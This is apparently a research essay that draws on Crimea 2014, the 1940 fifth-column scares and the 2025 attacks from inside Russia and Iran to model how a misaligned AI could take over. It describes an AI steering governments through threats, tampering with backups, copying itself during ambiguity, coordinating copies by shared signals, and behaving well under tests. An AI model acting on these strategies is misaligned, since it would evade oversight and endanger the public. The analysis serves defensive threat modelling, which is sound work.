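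The two cases don't show that removing one person works better than killing many, because the countries differed in too many other ways. Iran had spent two decades preparing for an attack of this kind, and it could hurt the world economy from its own coast, which Venezuela could not. Iran's leaders believed their system's survival was at stake, while Rodríguez could keep her office by cooperating. If American forces had captured only Khamenei, the Guard might have fought just as hard, and some of Maduro's colleagues may have been ready to make a deal before he was removed.

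The two cases are not independent. The same American government chose both targets, and the easy capture in January may have encouraged it to attack in February. Both governments kept functioning, which is consistent with the finding that old, bureaucratic organizations usually outlast their leaders, but two linked cases are too few to estimate how often governments survive such attacks.

Both attacks also left the rest of the world functioning. Pakistan carried messages between Washington and Tehran, and Iran could see from foreign markets whether closing the strait was hurting its enemies. If an AI attacked many governments at once, none of them could rely on undamaged outsiders in the same way. However, no one was likely to come to the defense of Iran or Venezuela, while people everywhere would have a reason to help a government under attack by an AI, if they knew about the attack.

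The cases show only that a government can still act after losing its head of state and, in Iran's case, much of its high command, and that an attacker can gain influence over a government without first paralyzing it.

### Disabling a government and steering it

Disabling a government takes away its ability to make decisions and have them carried out, while steering it leaves that ability intact and changes what it decides. Warden wanted paralysis partly because it made the enemy's cooperation unnecessary, but steering depends entirely on that cooperation.

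An AI that still needed human labor would usually gain more from steering a government than from disabling it, because a working government could keep production running and stop anyone from shutting the AI down. The government would also already have police and tax offices, which take years to build. Its officials would carry on, as they did in Venezuela, and that would solve much of the consolidation problem. An AI that no longer needed people would benefit less from all this, and might aim only to disable governments for long enough to build its own strength.

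To steer a government, an attacker needs someone in office who prefers compliance to the alternatives, subordinates who obey that person, and a way to tell whether it is getting what it asked for. The United States could credibly threaten Rodríguez with another raid because it had just carried one out, and it could offer relief from sanctions. An AI might threaten to switch off services a country relied on, or offer officials money or useful advice. A threat it could carry out only once would give it much less leverage than an air force and a navy give the United States, particularly if carrying it out revealed how the AI had got in.

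Disabling a government can also make it harder to control. The strikes on Iran killed many of the people the United States might have made a deal with. The survivors had little reason to trust an American offer, since the United States had already attacked Iran twice during negotiations. Isolated units may also not receive an order to stop fighting. An attacker that wants obedience therefore has to leave the chain of command working, but its victims could then use that chain to organize against it if its hold on the leader weakens.

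Venezuela shows influence without paralysis, but only partial control. Rodríguez still negotiates the terms, and Venezuelans know who is pressuring her and can campaign against the arrangement. A takeover would need control that did not depend on one politician's calculations, and would need it over every government able to interfere. That may be far fewer than all governments, since only a few countries host most of the computing that an advanced AI would run on.

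An attacker could also combine the two methods, as the United States did in Caracas when it disabled some defenses for a few hours and then dealt with whoever was left in charge. If an AI takeover went that way, strategic paralysis would describe only its opening hours well. The takeover would also be harder to notice, because a steered government keeps paying pensions and answering letters, whereas people soon realize that something is wrong when ministries cannot send orders.

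## Crimea in 2014: paralysis through undeclared action

When Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, it denied that the soldiers were its own, whereas it was clear who had captured Maduro and killed Khamenei. Russia annexed the peninsula, which had about two million people, 19 days after the seizure of the Crimean parliament. Ukraine's garrison had more troops and much heavier weapons than the Russian force that first moved against it, but it offered almost no resistance.

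The operation followed a revolution in which President Viktor Yanukovych fled after months of protests in Kyiv and an interim government that wanted closer ties with the West took over. Vladimir Putin later boasted on television that he had given the order on 22 February to "start working on returning Crimea to Russia", as Connell and Evans report in *Russia's "Ambiguous Warfare" and Implications for the U.S. Marine Corps* (2015).

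### From the parliament building to annexation

*Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study for the US Army, reconstructs the operation day by day. Russia already had a naval base at Sevastopol under an agreement with Ukraine. On 24 February, the city council installed a Russian citizen as mayor, and Russian naval infantry drove armored vehicles into the city square. The next day, a landing ship brought 200 special-forces soldiers. On 26 February, Putin ordered a surprise readiness check for 150,000 troops elsewhere in Russia. Such drills had been common since 2013, so this one did not look unusual, but it gave cover for planes carrying troops to an area just east of Crimea.

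On the night of 26–27 February, about 50 special-forces soldiers posing as a local militia seized the Crimean parliament and raised a Russian flag over it. Security cameras recorded local police helping them in. The parliament then dismissed Crimea's prime minister and appointed Sergey Aksyonov, whose party had won less than 4% of the vote in 2010. Igor Girkin, a Russian who later led fighters in eastern Ukraine, recalled that paramilitaries had to round up deputies for the vote on joining Russia.

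Soldiers without insignia surrounded the Belbek airbase later on 27 February. On 28 February, Russian attack helicopters crossed into Crimea, and troops seized Simferopol airport and began flying in paratroopers. More troops arrived by ship on 1 and 2 March and spread across the peninsula. At most Ukrainian bases, they surrounded the site, talked to the commander and waited. Russian ships trapped the Ukrainian fleet in port, and the Ukrainian navy's commander changed sides.

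On 4 March, Putin told reporters that there were no Russian soldiers in Crimea and that Russia did not plan to annex it. Russian forces cut the landlines between Ukrainian bases and the mainland, apparently jammed mobile phones in some places, and cut power to some bases. About a week into the operation, Kyiv had lost effective command of its units in Crimea. Russian forces also took nine Ukrainian television channels off the air, though people with satellite dishes could still watch them. From 6 March, regular Russian units crossed the Kerch Strait with artillery and air defenses.

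The new Crimean authorities first announced a referendum for 25 May, then moved it to 30 March and finally to 16 March. They reported that 97% of voters chose Russia and that 83% of the electorate took part, but Kofman and colleagues give an estimated turnout of 30–50%. The vote decided little because Russia already controlled Crimea. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had "exercised effective control" since February 2014 (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Russia signed the annexation treaty on 18 March and took the remaining bases over the following week. Perhaps six people died in connection with the operation.

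### How many soldiers changed sides

Ukraine had between 15,000 and 18,800 personnel in Crimea, mostly in the navy, with 41 tanks, 160 infantry fighting vehicles and 47 artillery systems. Russia's Black Sea Fleet had about 12,000 people there, but only one brigade of infantry. According to Kofman and colleagues, Russia boxed in the Ukrainian forces in late February with part of that brigade and several hundred special-forces soldiers.

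Most of the garrison never returned to Ukrainian service. The armed forces figures below come from the Ukrainian defense ministry, as reported in UNIAN's *Third of Ukraine troops choose to move to mainland after Crimea annexation*. The figures for the security service (SBU) come from a document cited in UAWire's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry*.

| Group | In Crimea on 1 March 2014 | Came to mainland Ukraine | Share |
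|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 4,637 | 1,649 | 36% |
| Other ranks | 8,831 | 2,342 | 27% |
| Armed forces in total | 13,468 | 3,991 | 30% |
| Security service | 1,619 | 217 | 13% |

Some of the soldiers who stayed in Crimea resigned instead of joining the Russian army. Russia's defense minister said 8,000 had applied to join, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says All Ukrainian Servicemen Left Crimea* (2014). If he was right, that was about 60% of the garrison. Many soldiers had homes and families on the peninsula, and Russia promised them their old ranks and better pay. In The Moscow Times' *With Russia Controlling Crimea, Ukrainian Army Allegiances Waver* (2014), a soldier from a missile base recalls a local woman telling him, "Go surrender. They pay more." He left anyway, though his two-year-old son stayed behind.

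Despite these figures, the timing of the defections doesn't support disloyalty as the reason Ukraine lost Crimea. The local police and the Berkut, a special police unit, went over to Russia almost immediately. But Russia persuaded few soldiers to defect until after the annexation, when staying loyal meant leaving home, even though it used threats, promises and power cuts. Disloyalty mattered earlier because leaders in Kyiv expected it and doubted that their orders would have any effect.

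### Why Kyiv did not fight

Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council met on 28 February, the day after the seizure of Crimea's parliament. A Ukrainian parliamentary committee released the official record, *Стенограма засідання Ради національної безпеки і оборони*, two years later, after what its chairman called "insinuation and speculation", according to RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors*. The committee probably expected the record to help the government's reputation, but most of the speakers sound frightened and unsure.

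Ukraine's inaction has three common explanations: its leaders did not know who was acting, feared a larger war, or had been in office too briefly to organize a response.

The officials at the meeting knew that Russia was responsible. Oleksandr Turchynov, the acting president, opened by describing direct aggression by a neighboring state. That morning he had already told parliament that Russian armed forces were involved (Verkhovna Rada, *Oleksandr Turchynov*, 2014). The head of the SBU blamed soldiers of the Black Sea Fleet, some of them in disguise. People in Crimea often knew too. A medical instructor at the besieged base in Feodosia told the Kyiv Post that the soldiers outside had trained with the Ukrainian marines and marched beside them in a parade the previous May.

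The missing insignia were more useful against outsiders. Prime Minister Arseniy Yatsenyuk asked for photographs, video and the identities of the unmarked men because Ukraine needed evidence to show its partners. The head of foreign intelligence thought Ukraine could hope for support only after documenting the aggression. Kofman and colleagues argue that Western officials urged caution because they mistook Russia's denials for a sign that it might want a way out of the crisis.

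Leaders in Kyiv were much less sure what Russia wanted. Turchynov had information that Russian commanders were considering annexation. Yulia Tymoshenko, who led the largest party in the coalition, expected Crimea to become something like Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia with Russian support. Others feared an invasion of the whole country. Kofman and colleagues take the changing referendum dates as a sign that Russia itself launched the operation without a fixed political outcome in mind.

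The council also seems to have overestimated the force it was facing. The acting defense minister, Ihor Tenyukh, said that Russia already had more than 20,000 combat troops in Crimea, a number that is hard to reconcile with the RAND figures. Tymoshenko said that Russian soldiers outnumbered Ukrainian ones ten to one.

Fear of a larger war dominated the discussion. Tenyukh reported 38,000 Russian troops with 761 tanks near the border, and warned that if they crossed in the morning, they could be in Kyiv by evening. Yatsenyuk argued that martial law would amount to declaring war and would give Russia the excuse it wanted, as he thought had happened in Georgia in 2008. American and German officials had asked Ukraine to take no active steps. During the meeting, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament telephoned Turchynov to pass on threats from Putin, including that Russia would hunt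 down Ukraine's leaders as war criminals if even one Russian died.

The government was new, which caused practical problems. *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (Euromaidan Press, 2019) includes a list of participants showing that the prime minister, defense minister and interior minister had taken office the day before the meeting. They met in an unsecured room because they had no time to arrange a better one. The foreign minister could not say what Ukraine would have to do to end the agreement on Russia's naval base. Yatsenyuk said the treasury account was empty, and the SBU chief warned that many soldiers and police officers did not accept the new authorities.

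The three explanations tend to leave out Ukraine's military weakness. Tenyukh could gather about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers from the whole country, and thought that at most 2,000 of the 15,000 in Crimea would obey an order to shoot. A long-established government with the same army might also have held back.

When Turchynov called a vote on martial law, only he supported it. The council then agreed unanimously to put the armed forces on full combat readiness, but most members wanted to gain time for diplomacy and for rebuilding the army. On this evidence, fear of a larger war explains the decision best, and Ukraine's weakness made that fear reasonable. The government's inexperience probably made its response slower and less organized. Uncertainty about who was acting explains very little of Kyiv's response, though it explains more of the hesitation among Ukraine's partners.

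Russia had therefore deterred the council without paralyzing it, since its members could still meet, argue and vote. The garrison came closer to paralysis, with thousands of armed people staying where they were, cut off from one another, until holding out no longer had a purpose. Turchynov ordered that troops could use weapons if anyone stormed their bases, but Russian soldiers mostly stayed outside. According to *With Crimea Secure, Russia's Focus Shifts to Ukrainian Mainland*, the Ukrainian troops were under orders not to use force. The defense ministry authorized deadly force in self-defense on 18 March, after a Ukrainian soldier had been killed, so the earlier permission may never have reached the bases clearly.

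### Bases on the inside and other advantages

Kofman and colleagues conclude that Russia owed its success as much to favorable circumstances as to good execution. Its most important advantage was the lawful military presence it already had in Crimea. Gorenburg (2014), in *Crimea taught us a lesson, but not how the Russian military fights*, points out that a 1997 treaty allowed Russia up to 25,000 troops there, far more than it normally kept. Russia broke the agreement by moving troops without notice, but it could claim the numbers were legal. On 27 February, a ship carrying 300 soldiers went through the ordinary border procedures.

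At the council meeting, Turchynov wanted to close the airspace over Crimea. Tenyukh supported this but said it would not help, because Russian military controllers would guide the planes in. Ukraine could withdraw its permission to fly, but it no longer controlled the places where that would have stopped the flights.

Geography also helped Russia, because Crimea is nearly an island and troops could seal it off by holding a few places. Nearby Russian forces were already on high alert because of the Winter Olympics in Sochi. Russian soldiers spoke the same language as most Crimeans, who were used to seeing them.

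Kyiv also made mistakes. On 23 February, its parliament voted to remove Russian's official status, which frightened Russian speakers even though Turchynov never signed the change. Two days later, the interior minister disbanded the Berkut, just after its Crimean members came home from fighting protesters in Kyiv. Many then manned checkpoints for Russia. By comparison, Kofman and colleagues found little sign that Russia's information campaign helped the operation, partly because most Crimeans had been watching Russian television for years.

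Nobody fought back, so the operation is poor evidence of how such a force would cope with resistance. Even unarmed people caused the Russian troops problems. When 300 Ukrainian soldiers marched out of Belbek without weapons, followed by Western journalists, the Russian soldiers at a checkpoint fired into the air and called their superiors for instructions. Russia's failed attack on Kyiv in 2022 also supports the study's conclusion that Crimea would be difficult to repeat.

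### Similar means in eastern Ukraine

Russia used some of the same methods in eastern Ukraine that spring. Crowds and armed men seized public buildings, Russia denied involvement, and its army gathered near the border. In early March, protesters occupied regional headquarters in Kharkiv, Donetsk and Luhansk, but police retook them all by 10 March. In April, armed groups led by Girkin and others took buildings in Slovyansk and other towns. Ukraine began a military operation on 15 April.

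| | Crimea, late February | Eastern Ukraine, April and May |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's role | Denied by Russia, known to Kyiv | Denied by Russia, with its control over some fighters still unclear |
| Russian troops near the border | About 38,000, by Ukraine's estimate | More than 40,000 |
| Age of the Ukrainian government | Less than a week | One to three months |
| Main force on the ground | Elite Russian soldiers | Local fighters, Russian volunteers and some Russian operatives |
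| Ukrainian response | Almost no armed resistance | Arrests, volunteer battalions and an army offensive |

Ukraine's first attempt went badly. Crowds and crude checkpoints stopped its columns, and one airborne brigade lost six armored vehicles without a fight. But resistance grew, some of it from outside the government. Ihor Kolomoisky, a billionaire whom Kyiv had made a regional governor, paid for volunteer battalions. Another billionaire, Rinat Akhmetov, sent thousands of steelworkers to restore order in Mariupol. On 26 May, separatists attacked Donetsk airport and reportedly lost more than 50 fighters, many to friendly fire. By August, Ukrainian forces were close to encircling the separatists, and Russia had to send in perhaps 4,000 regular troops.

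In April, Ukraine fought even though it still feared an invasion and Russia still denied its role. So neither fear nor denial is enough to stop a government from acting, and they can't fully explain why Ukraine held back in February. Kofman and colleagues think the threat on the border became less frightening the longer Russia didn't act on it. The government had also had time to mobilize, and after losing Crimea it could no longer hope that restraint would satisfy Moscow.

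Eastern Ukraine differed from Crimea in too many other ways to be a clean test. The study argues that Russia was trying to force Ukraine to give its regions more power and did not want to annex the east. Russia also relied on local agitators and volunteers whom it struggled to control, in a region whose population was much larger than Crimea's and less enthusiastic about Russia. A Ukrainian military intelligence official later attributed the failure of Russia's wider plans to Ukrainian countermeasures, Russian miscalculation and resistance by citizens (Verkhovna Rada, 2016). The undeclared attack still achieved something, since the separatists kept part of the region.

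### When an undeclared attack works

Connell and Evans, summarizing a meeting of experts, use the term "ambiguous warfare" for deploying troops and proxies in a way that hides the attacker's direct role. One expert thought it works only if the attacker can credibly threaten something worse. The attacker's denials then give others a reason to wait, while its threats discourage the victim from fighting.

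A simple comparison shows how these reasons combine. Let p be the defender's estimate of the chance that the suspected attack is real. Waiting would cost L if it is real, and acting would cost F if it is a false alarm. If the attack is real, acting may also provoke the attacker into doing further harm, W. Acting is then better than waiting when

p × (L − W) > (1 − p) × F

Suppose F is 10 and L is 30. If the attacker cannot retaliate, W is 0, and the defender should act once it is more than 25% sure. If W is 20, it needs to be more than 50% sure. If W is 30 or more, it should wait however good the evidence is. Most of Ukraine's leaders seem to have believed they were in this last position, which is why they did not fight even though they knew who the soldiers were.

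A misaligned AI that acted without declaring hostility could be much harder to recognize than Russia was. Soldiers without insignia are still obviously soldiers, whereas a failed payment system or a deleted backup may look like a software bug, a careless employee or a human hacker. People might argue about whether there was an attack at all, which would keep p low. If hospitals and banks relied on the suspected system, switching it off over a false alarm would do a lot of harm, so F would be high.

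Such ambiguity would help the AI most when delay hurt people more than it hurt the AI. In Crimea, Russia's position improved every day as ships and planes arrived, and Ukraine lost any realistic chance of a counterattack once regular units started crossing. An AI could use a week's delay to copy itself, gain more permissions or tamper with backups. But delay can also help the defender. Ukraine's leaders wanted time to rebuild their army, and by the summer they had a force that could fight in the east, though they had already lost Crimea. If investigators were closing off an AI's access faster than it found new access, staying hidden would gain it little.

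People can also make it safer to act on weak evidence. If a hospital can manage for a day without a suspect system, a false alarm does less harm. In the example, reducing F from 10 to 1 lowers the required certainty from 25% to about 3%, as long as the AI cannot retaliate. Institutions should also decide beforehand who may withdraw an AI's permissions and how. Ukraine's ministers had not worked this out for the Russian base. Institutions also need a way to enforce that decision without using systems the AI already controls. Otherwise they may end up like Turchynov, who closed the airspace while the other side was directing the planes in it.

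The comparison with Russia works well for inside access, but not for most of what made Russian control of Crimea permanent. Russia had an army ready to hold the territory, and within weeks it could bring in artillery, pay salaries and run the police. An AI would first have to find people or machines to do that work.

Russia also had some local support. Ukraine's interior minister told the council that most Crimeans were pro-Russian, although Crimean Tatars and many others opposed the takeover. An AI might buy help or deceive people into giving it, but few people would see its rule as a return to their home country.

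Russia's nuclear weapons discouraged other countries from intervening, and its army on the border frightened Ukraine. Good evidence did not move the council in Kyiv to act, but it could lead people to act quickly against an AI without comparable threats, which would have a low W. Russia could threaten Ukraine by telephone while denying its role in public because leaders in Kyiv already knew who was behind the soldiers. An AI might threaten to shut down power or water, but doing so would reveal its presence, so an AI that still depended on going unnoticed could not make that threat.

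## Fifth columns and insider sabotage, real and imagined

In Crimea, Russia could count on bases it already held and on local police who changed sides. People at war have often feared something much bigger, a secret organization of traitors that waits for a signal and then disables the country from inside. Historians have mostly found that such organizations were small or didn't exist, but wartime searches for them did a great deal of harm.

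### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "fifth column" comes from the Spanish Civil War. In the autumn of 1936, rebel troops under General Francisco Franco were advancing on Madrid in four columns. On 3 October, the communist newspaper Mundo Obrero reported a threat by another rebel general, Emilio Mola, that a fifth column already inside the city would begin the attack.

Nobody has found the original statement. A German diplomat mentioned a similar remark in a telegram three days earlier but attributed it to Franco, and within two weeks a Madrid newspaper credited a third general. The Dutch historian Louis de Jong searched the works by and about Mola but found neither the date nor the exact words (*The German Fifth Column in the Second World War*, De Jong and Geyl, 1956). According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the rebels had no organization in Madrid at the time.

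People were already being killed on suspicion before the phrase appeared. In August and September, left-wing groups had arrested real or supposed supporters of Franco by the thousand, and every morning dozens of bodies lay in the streets. De Jong thought the phrase caught on because it named an enemy whom people feared but could not see. More house searches followed, and from 8 October the authorities arrested large numbers of army officers. In November and December, guards took more than two thousand prisoners out of the city's jails and shot them, partly for fear that the prisoners would join Franco's army if it broke through.

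A real network did form later. It was in contact with the officers whose coup in March 1939 ended Madrid's resistance, but by then Franco had almost won the war.

### What insiders did for Germany in 1940

Between April and June 1940, Germany conquered Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and many people could not believe it had done so without help from inside. Vlekke (1954), reviewing de Jong's book, suggests that fear of fifth columns was greater than in earlier wars because motorized troops advanced faster than anyone expected and parachutists landed behind the defenses. People also remembered Czechoslovakia, a well-armed state that Germany had destroyed without a war.

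The American reporter Leland Stowe wrote that Germany had taken Norway's capital and ports through "a gigantic conspiracy" of Nazi agents and Norwegian traitors. But on 6 May, Norway's foreign minister announced that he had found no confirmed case of treachery. According to Weapons and Warfare, de Jong concluded that the Germans had used no special forces in Norway apart from regular airborne troops. German planners kept the invasion secret even from sympathizers and got much of their information from tourist guides.

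Vidkun Quisling, whose name became a word for traitor, contributed very little to Germany's conquest of Norway. He was a former defense minister whose fascist party won about 2% of the vote and no seats in 1936. In December 1939 he met Hitler and asked for help with a coup. A few days before the invasion he answered German officers' questions about Norway's defenses, but the Germans did not tell him their plans. On the evening of 9 April, with German troops already in Oslo, he went to a radio studio, declared himself prime minister and canceled the order to mobilize. He told a regimental commander to arrest the real government and sent an order to Oslo's chief of police, but both men ignored him.

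Quisling may have made Germany's conquest of Norway harder. Germany's ambassador wanted the existing government to accept the occupation, as Denmark's had done. Hitler instead demanded that King Haakon appoint Quisling, and the king told his ministers that he would rather abdicate. They backed him unanimously and urged Norwegians to keep resisting. Germany dropped Quisling after six days. He headed a government again from 1942, but under a German commissioner and with a German army to protect him.

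The rumors had more basis in fact in the Netherlands, where Germany used about 4,500 parachutists. Witnesses reported them dressed as priests, policemen and postmen, and the Dutch foreign minister said some had landed dressed as nuns. A wartime magazine article, TracesOfWar's *The Dutch Did All That Brave Men Could Do*, describes "not one front but a thousand". *Lesson of Holland*, a newspaper article from 10 June 1940, blames the surrender mainly on the loss of the Moerdijk bridge to parachutists and to soldiers in Dutch uniforms who had hidden in barges.

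Ordinary parachutists took the Moerdijk bridges, but disguised soldiers did operate elsewhere. Anne Frank House says Germans in Dutch uniforms overpowered the guards of the railway bridge at Gennep, near the border. Most similar attempts on border bridges failed, but at Gennep German trains crossed the river and carried troops through the next Dutch defensive line. The serious damage done by this small unit gave Dutch soldiers some reason to doubt anyone in a Dutch uniform. According to KB's *May days 1940*, veterans and patriotic writers argued for decades with more detached military historians about how far treason and trickery explained the defeat.

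In Belgium, newspapers accused the fascist party Rex and the Flemish nationalist party VNV of working for Hitler. Martin (1980), in *De Duitse "Vijfde Kolonne" in België 1936-1940*, checked the accusation against German foreign ministry files. Rex had received about half a million Reichsmarks in 1936 to buy newsprint, and the VNV's newspaper got 800 Reichsmarks a month for a time. But the German government turned down most of the Belgians who offered their services. German diplomats also avoided encouraging the smaller Flemish groups because they feared worsening divisions among radical nationalists.

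Martin concludes that no fifth column as such existed in Belgium and that Germany did not need one. Belgian neutrality suited Germany, which had friendly contacts with officials, businesses and newspapers. The head of Belgian state security even exchanged information with the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, probably about communists and refugees. So Germany got more from respectable Belgians who dealt with it through normal channels than from its secret admirers. The files are limited as evidence, since the German foreign ministry was not supposed to be involved in spying and its diplomats may have exaggerated their success.

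French engineers blew up the important bridges over the river Meuse, and the first Germans crossed mostly in boats. But the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, complained that the army had failed to destroy bridges there, and many people suspected treason. *Paralysis in Peer Conflict* (Venable, 2020) cites the historian Ernest May, who thought Germany won partly because the Allies failed to expect an attack through the Ardennes forest, an explanation that doesn't depend on treason.

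De Jong accepted that more had happened than anyone could still prove. But in a passage that Vlekke quotes, he argued that even if we multiplied the known cases, they would not come close to the fifth column people had imagined, which was everywhere and involved in everything. He found that the Germans had received much more real help in Poland and Yugoslavia, which had large German minorities.

Another historian, Jan Romein, objected that missing records do not prove that nothing happened. Vlekke agreed with the principle, but thought that de Jong had allowed for it and that de Jong and Romein were partly talking about different things. Germany certainly had individual spies, and historians can reasonably disagree about many single cases. De Jong convincingly rejected the claim of large-scale organized treason, which would have been much harder to hide.

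### The harm done by suspicion

Britain had hardly any traitors in 1940, so nearly all the harm came from looking for them. Sir Neville Bland, the British envoy to the Netherlands, came home and warned in a report that even "the paltriest kitchen maid" from Germany or Austria could be a danger. He wanted the government to intern every German and Austrian in the country.

The government's tribunals had already examined about 73,000 Germans and Austrians, most of them refugees from the Nazis, and found only 569 dangerous enough to detain. After the German victories, the government still interned around 27,000 people, including several thousand Italians, and shipped more than 7,000 of them to Canada and Australia. On 2 July, a German submarine sank one of the ships, the Arandora Star, killing about 800 people.

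The search also took time from people who were supposed to be preparing for an invasion. MI5, the security service, studied suspicious marks on telegraph poles, but Scouts and Girl Guides had made most of them. The air force flew patrols to look for signals cut into fields. General Edmund Ironside, who commanded the home forces, wrote in his diary that there was signaling "all over the place", but regretted that nobody could get any evidence. According to Weapons and Warfare, none of the reports MI5 investigated led to an enemy agent.

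Mass screening produces many false suspects when traitors are rare. Suppose 10 people in a population of 70,000 are traitors, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 9 traitors and about 3,500 innocent people, so only about 1 suspect in 390 is guilty. Interning a whole nationality is far less selective than this test.

A broad hunt for fifth columnists can also miss the insiders who matter. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, was among the internees. Britain released him and gave him work on the atomic bomb, and he passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. By contrast, MI5 caught Tyler Kent, an American embassy clerk who had taken home nearly two thousand secret documents. It did so by placing its own agents among the people he was meeting. A search for disguised parachutists would not have found Kent, because his access came from an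 ordinary job.

Suspicion did more immediate damage in countries that were already under attack. The Dutch authorities detained about 10,000 members and supporters of the Dutch Nazi party in May 1940. Soldiers who could have been fighting parachutists searched houses and shot at supposed snipers. A Dutch officer later recalled that every commander in the army had been rumored dead at least once. Soldiers also heard that their grenades contained sand. Belgium sent some of its suspects to France, where French soldiers shot 21 of them without trial at Abbeville on 20 May.

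Fear of traitors can slow a defender at least as much as traitors do. We can't measure how much it slowed the Dutch army, but it affected units all over the country, whereas the disguised soldiers at Gennep took one bridge.

An attacker can also encourage this fear on purpose. In May 1940, Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, told secret radio stations, which posed as French, to warn listeners about the fifth column and about Jewish refugees from Germany. An AI that wanted to avoid discovery could similarly accuse the people or other AI systems most likely to expose it.

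### Attacks from inside Russia and Iran in 2025

Two attacks in June 2025 show what real inside preparation can achieve. On 1 June, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. On 13 June, Israel began a twelve-day war against Iran, partly with drones that its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had placed inside the country.

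| | Ukraine's attack on Russia | Israel's attack on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 18 months | Months at least, and years by some Israeli accounts |
| Force used from inside | 117 drones, aimed at five air bases | An undisclosed number of drones and other weapons, aimed at air defenses and missile launchers |
| Force used from outside | None | About 200 aircraft in the opening attack |
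| Damage | 41 aircraft hit according to Ukraine, or about 20 hit and 10 destroyed according to US officials | Weaker air defenses and fewer launchers, with no reliable separate count |
| The target's response | More than 400 drones and 40 missiles fired at Ukraine in one night, five days later | Drones within hours, ballistic missiles that evening, and more than 500 missiles during the war |

The attack hurt Russia but did not paralyze it. Satellite images showed heavy damage at only two of the five bases. Russia had other bombers and other ways to attack Ukraine, and the people who gave the orders were unharmed. The damage may last, though, because Russia no longer builds the bombers it lost and can replace almost none of them.

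Iran was hurt more. On the first day, Israel killed the chief of Iran's armed forces and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. Aircraft did most of the damage, and the drones inside Iran made it safer for them to fly. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much worse Israel's air force would have done without the drones. Iranian missiles still reached Israel that evening, so Iran's command had recovered enough by then to organize an attack.

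Neither operation relied on a large number of traitors. The truck drivers in Russia reportedly did not know what they were carrying, just as Hezbollah's members had not known what was in their pagers. One likely reason is that a plot is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose each member of a plot has an independent 1% chance of giving it away in any month. A plot of 10 people then has a 16% chance of staying secret for 18 months, while a plot of 50 has about 1 chance in 8,500.

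Both attacks also led to a hunt for more insiders. Russian police stopped and searched trucks, which caused long queues. Iran's police said they had arrested 21,000 suspects during the war. Iran had already planned to expel large numbers of Afghans, but it now accused some of them of spying. About half a million left in just over two weeks.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it expected a great deal of inside help, including from officials its intelligence services had recruited to support a new government. Some people did help, especially in the south, but nearly a month into the war, *Ukraine War Mystery* (Goure, 2022) found no reports of a fifth column of Russian-speaking Ukrainians repeating what had happened in 2014.

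### What insiders do for an attacker

Insiders have helped attackers most with the first two of the six conditions, knowing which nodes are key and reaching them. Quisling could describe Norway's defenses, and the trucks brought small drones within range of bases thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. Insiders have been less useful for disabling enough nodes at once, because a secret operation usually has to be small.

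Insiders are also poor at doing damage faster than it can be repaired, because their first attack sets off a search for them. They have disrupted joint action too, but often through the fear they caused rather than anything they did.

Insiders have rarely consolidated control in a war without outside force. Quisling had Hitler's backing and a radio station but could not get a police chief to obey him. Germany had more than 300,000 troops in Norway by the end of the war. Ukraine and Israel did not try to take control of anything in their June 2025 operations.

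Military coups are the main exception. Since 1950, about half of several hundred coup attempts have succeeded, usually without a foreign army. But coup leaders already command soldiers and need other soldiers and officials to accept their orders. They take over a state that still works, much as an AI might steer a government instead of disabling it.

Mola's fifth column was supposed to help four others that were marching on Madrid. A misaligned AI would have no army on the way, so a coup is a better model than a fifth column for the last stage of a takeover.

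### AI systems as insiders

AI systems differ from human fifth columns in how they get in. Ukraine needed 18 months to smuggle drones into Russia, but companies and governments install AI systems themselves and give them the access they need to do useful work. An AI whose job was to run a payment system would already have access to it. Belgium is a closer comparison than Gennep, where the attackers wore disguises, because Germany's best contacts in Belgium came from ordinary cooperation.

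AI systems are also far more numerous than human agents. A spy service has to recruit each person separately, and each recruit may talk. An organization can start thousands of copies of an AI model in a day. If those copies had a hidden goal, they might not have to recruit each other or even meet, because each could work out the same plan alone. Human plots stay small because each additional member is a separate risk, but that would not be true of these copies.

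The possibility of a shared goal is probably the most important difference. Germany's sympathizers in Belgium disagreed with each other so much that German diplomats kept their distance from some of them. Copies of one model come from the same training, so they are likely to have similar aims. That gives them a reason to cooperate if they all want the same change in the world, but little reason to help each other if each copy only wants a high score on its own task. Models from different companies may not want the same thing at all.

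Even copies that wanted to cooperate would have to act at about the same time. They could send each other messages, but someone might read them. Alternatively, each copy could choose a public event as its signal to act and hope that the others had chosen the same one.

Defenders have some advantages that nobody had in 1940. They can record what an AI system does at work, stage situations to see whether it misbehaves, and repeat the test as often as they like. Developers have already recorded AI agents breaking rules. One copy's behavior is also evidence about every other copy of the same model, whereas investigators in 1940 learned almost nothing about one refugee by questioning another. The main difficulty is that a capable system may recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

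Because copies are alike, mistakes about them are also larger. The test in the example with 70,000 people missed one traitor in ten, but investigators who wrongly clear a model with a hidden goal miss every copy of it. If they wrongly condemn a safe model, they lose all the work its copies were doing.

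## What deployed AI systems show about inside access and speed

AI systems already work inside many of the organizations that would have to respond to a takeover, so there is direct evidence of how AI insiders behave. Developers have published records of agents that broke into outside systems, and researchers have tested what models do when they have a chance to betray an employer. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that built the systems.

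### The access agents hold

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 300 million people used AI tools each month in 2024. More than a billion people now use AI. Many of them only ask questions, but people who use agents must also give them permission to act. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, these agents can browse the web, send email and buy things through any account the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

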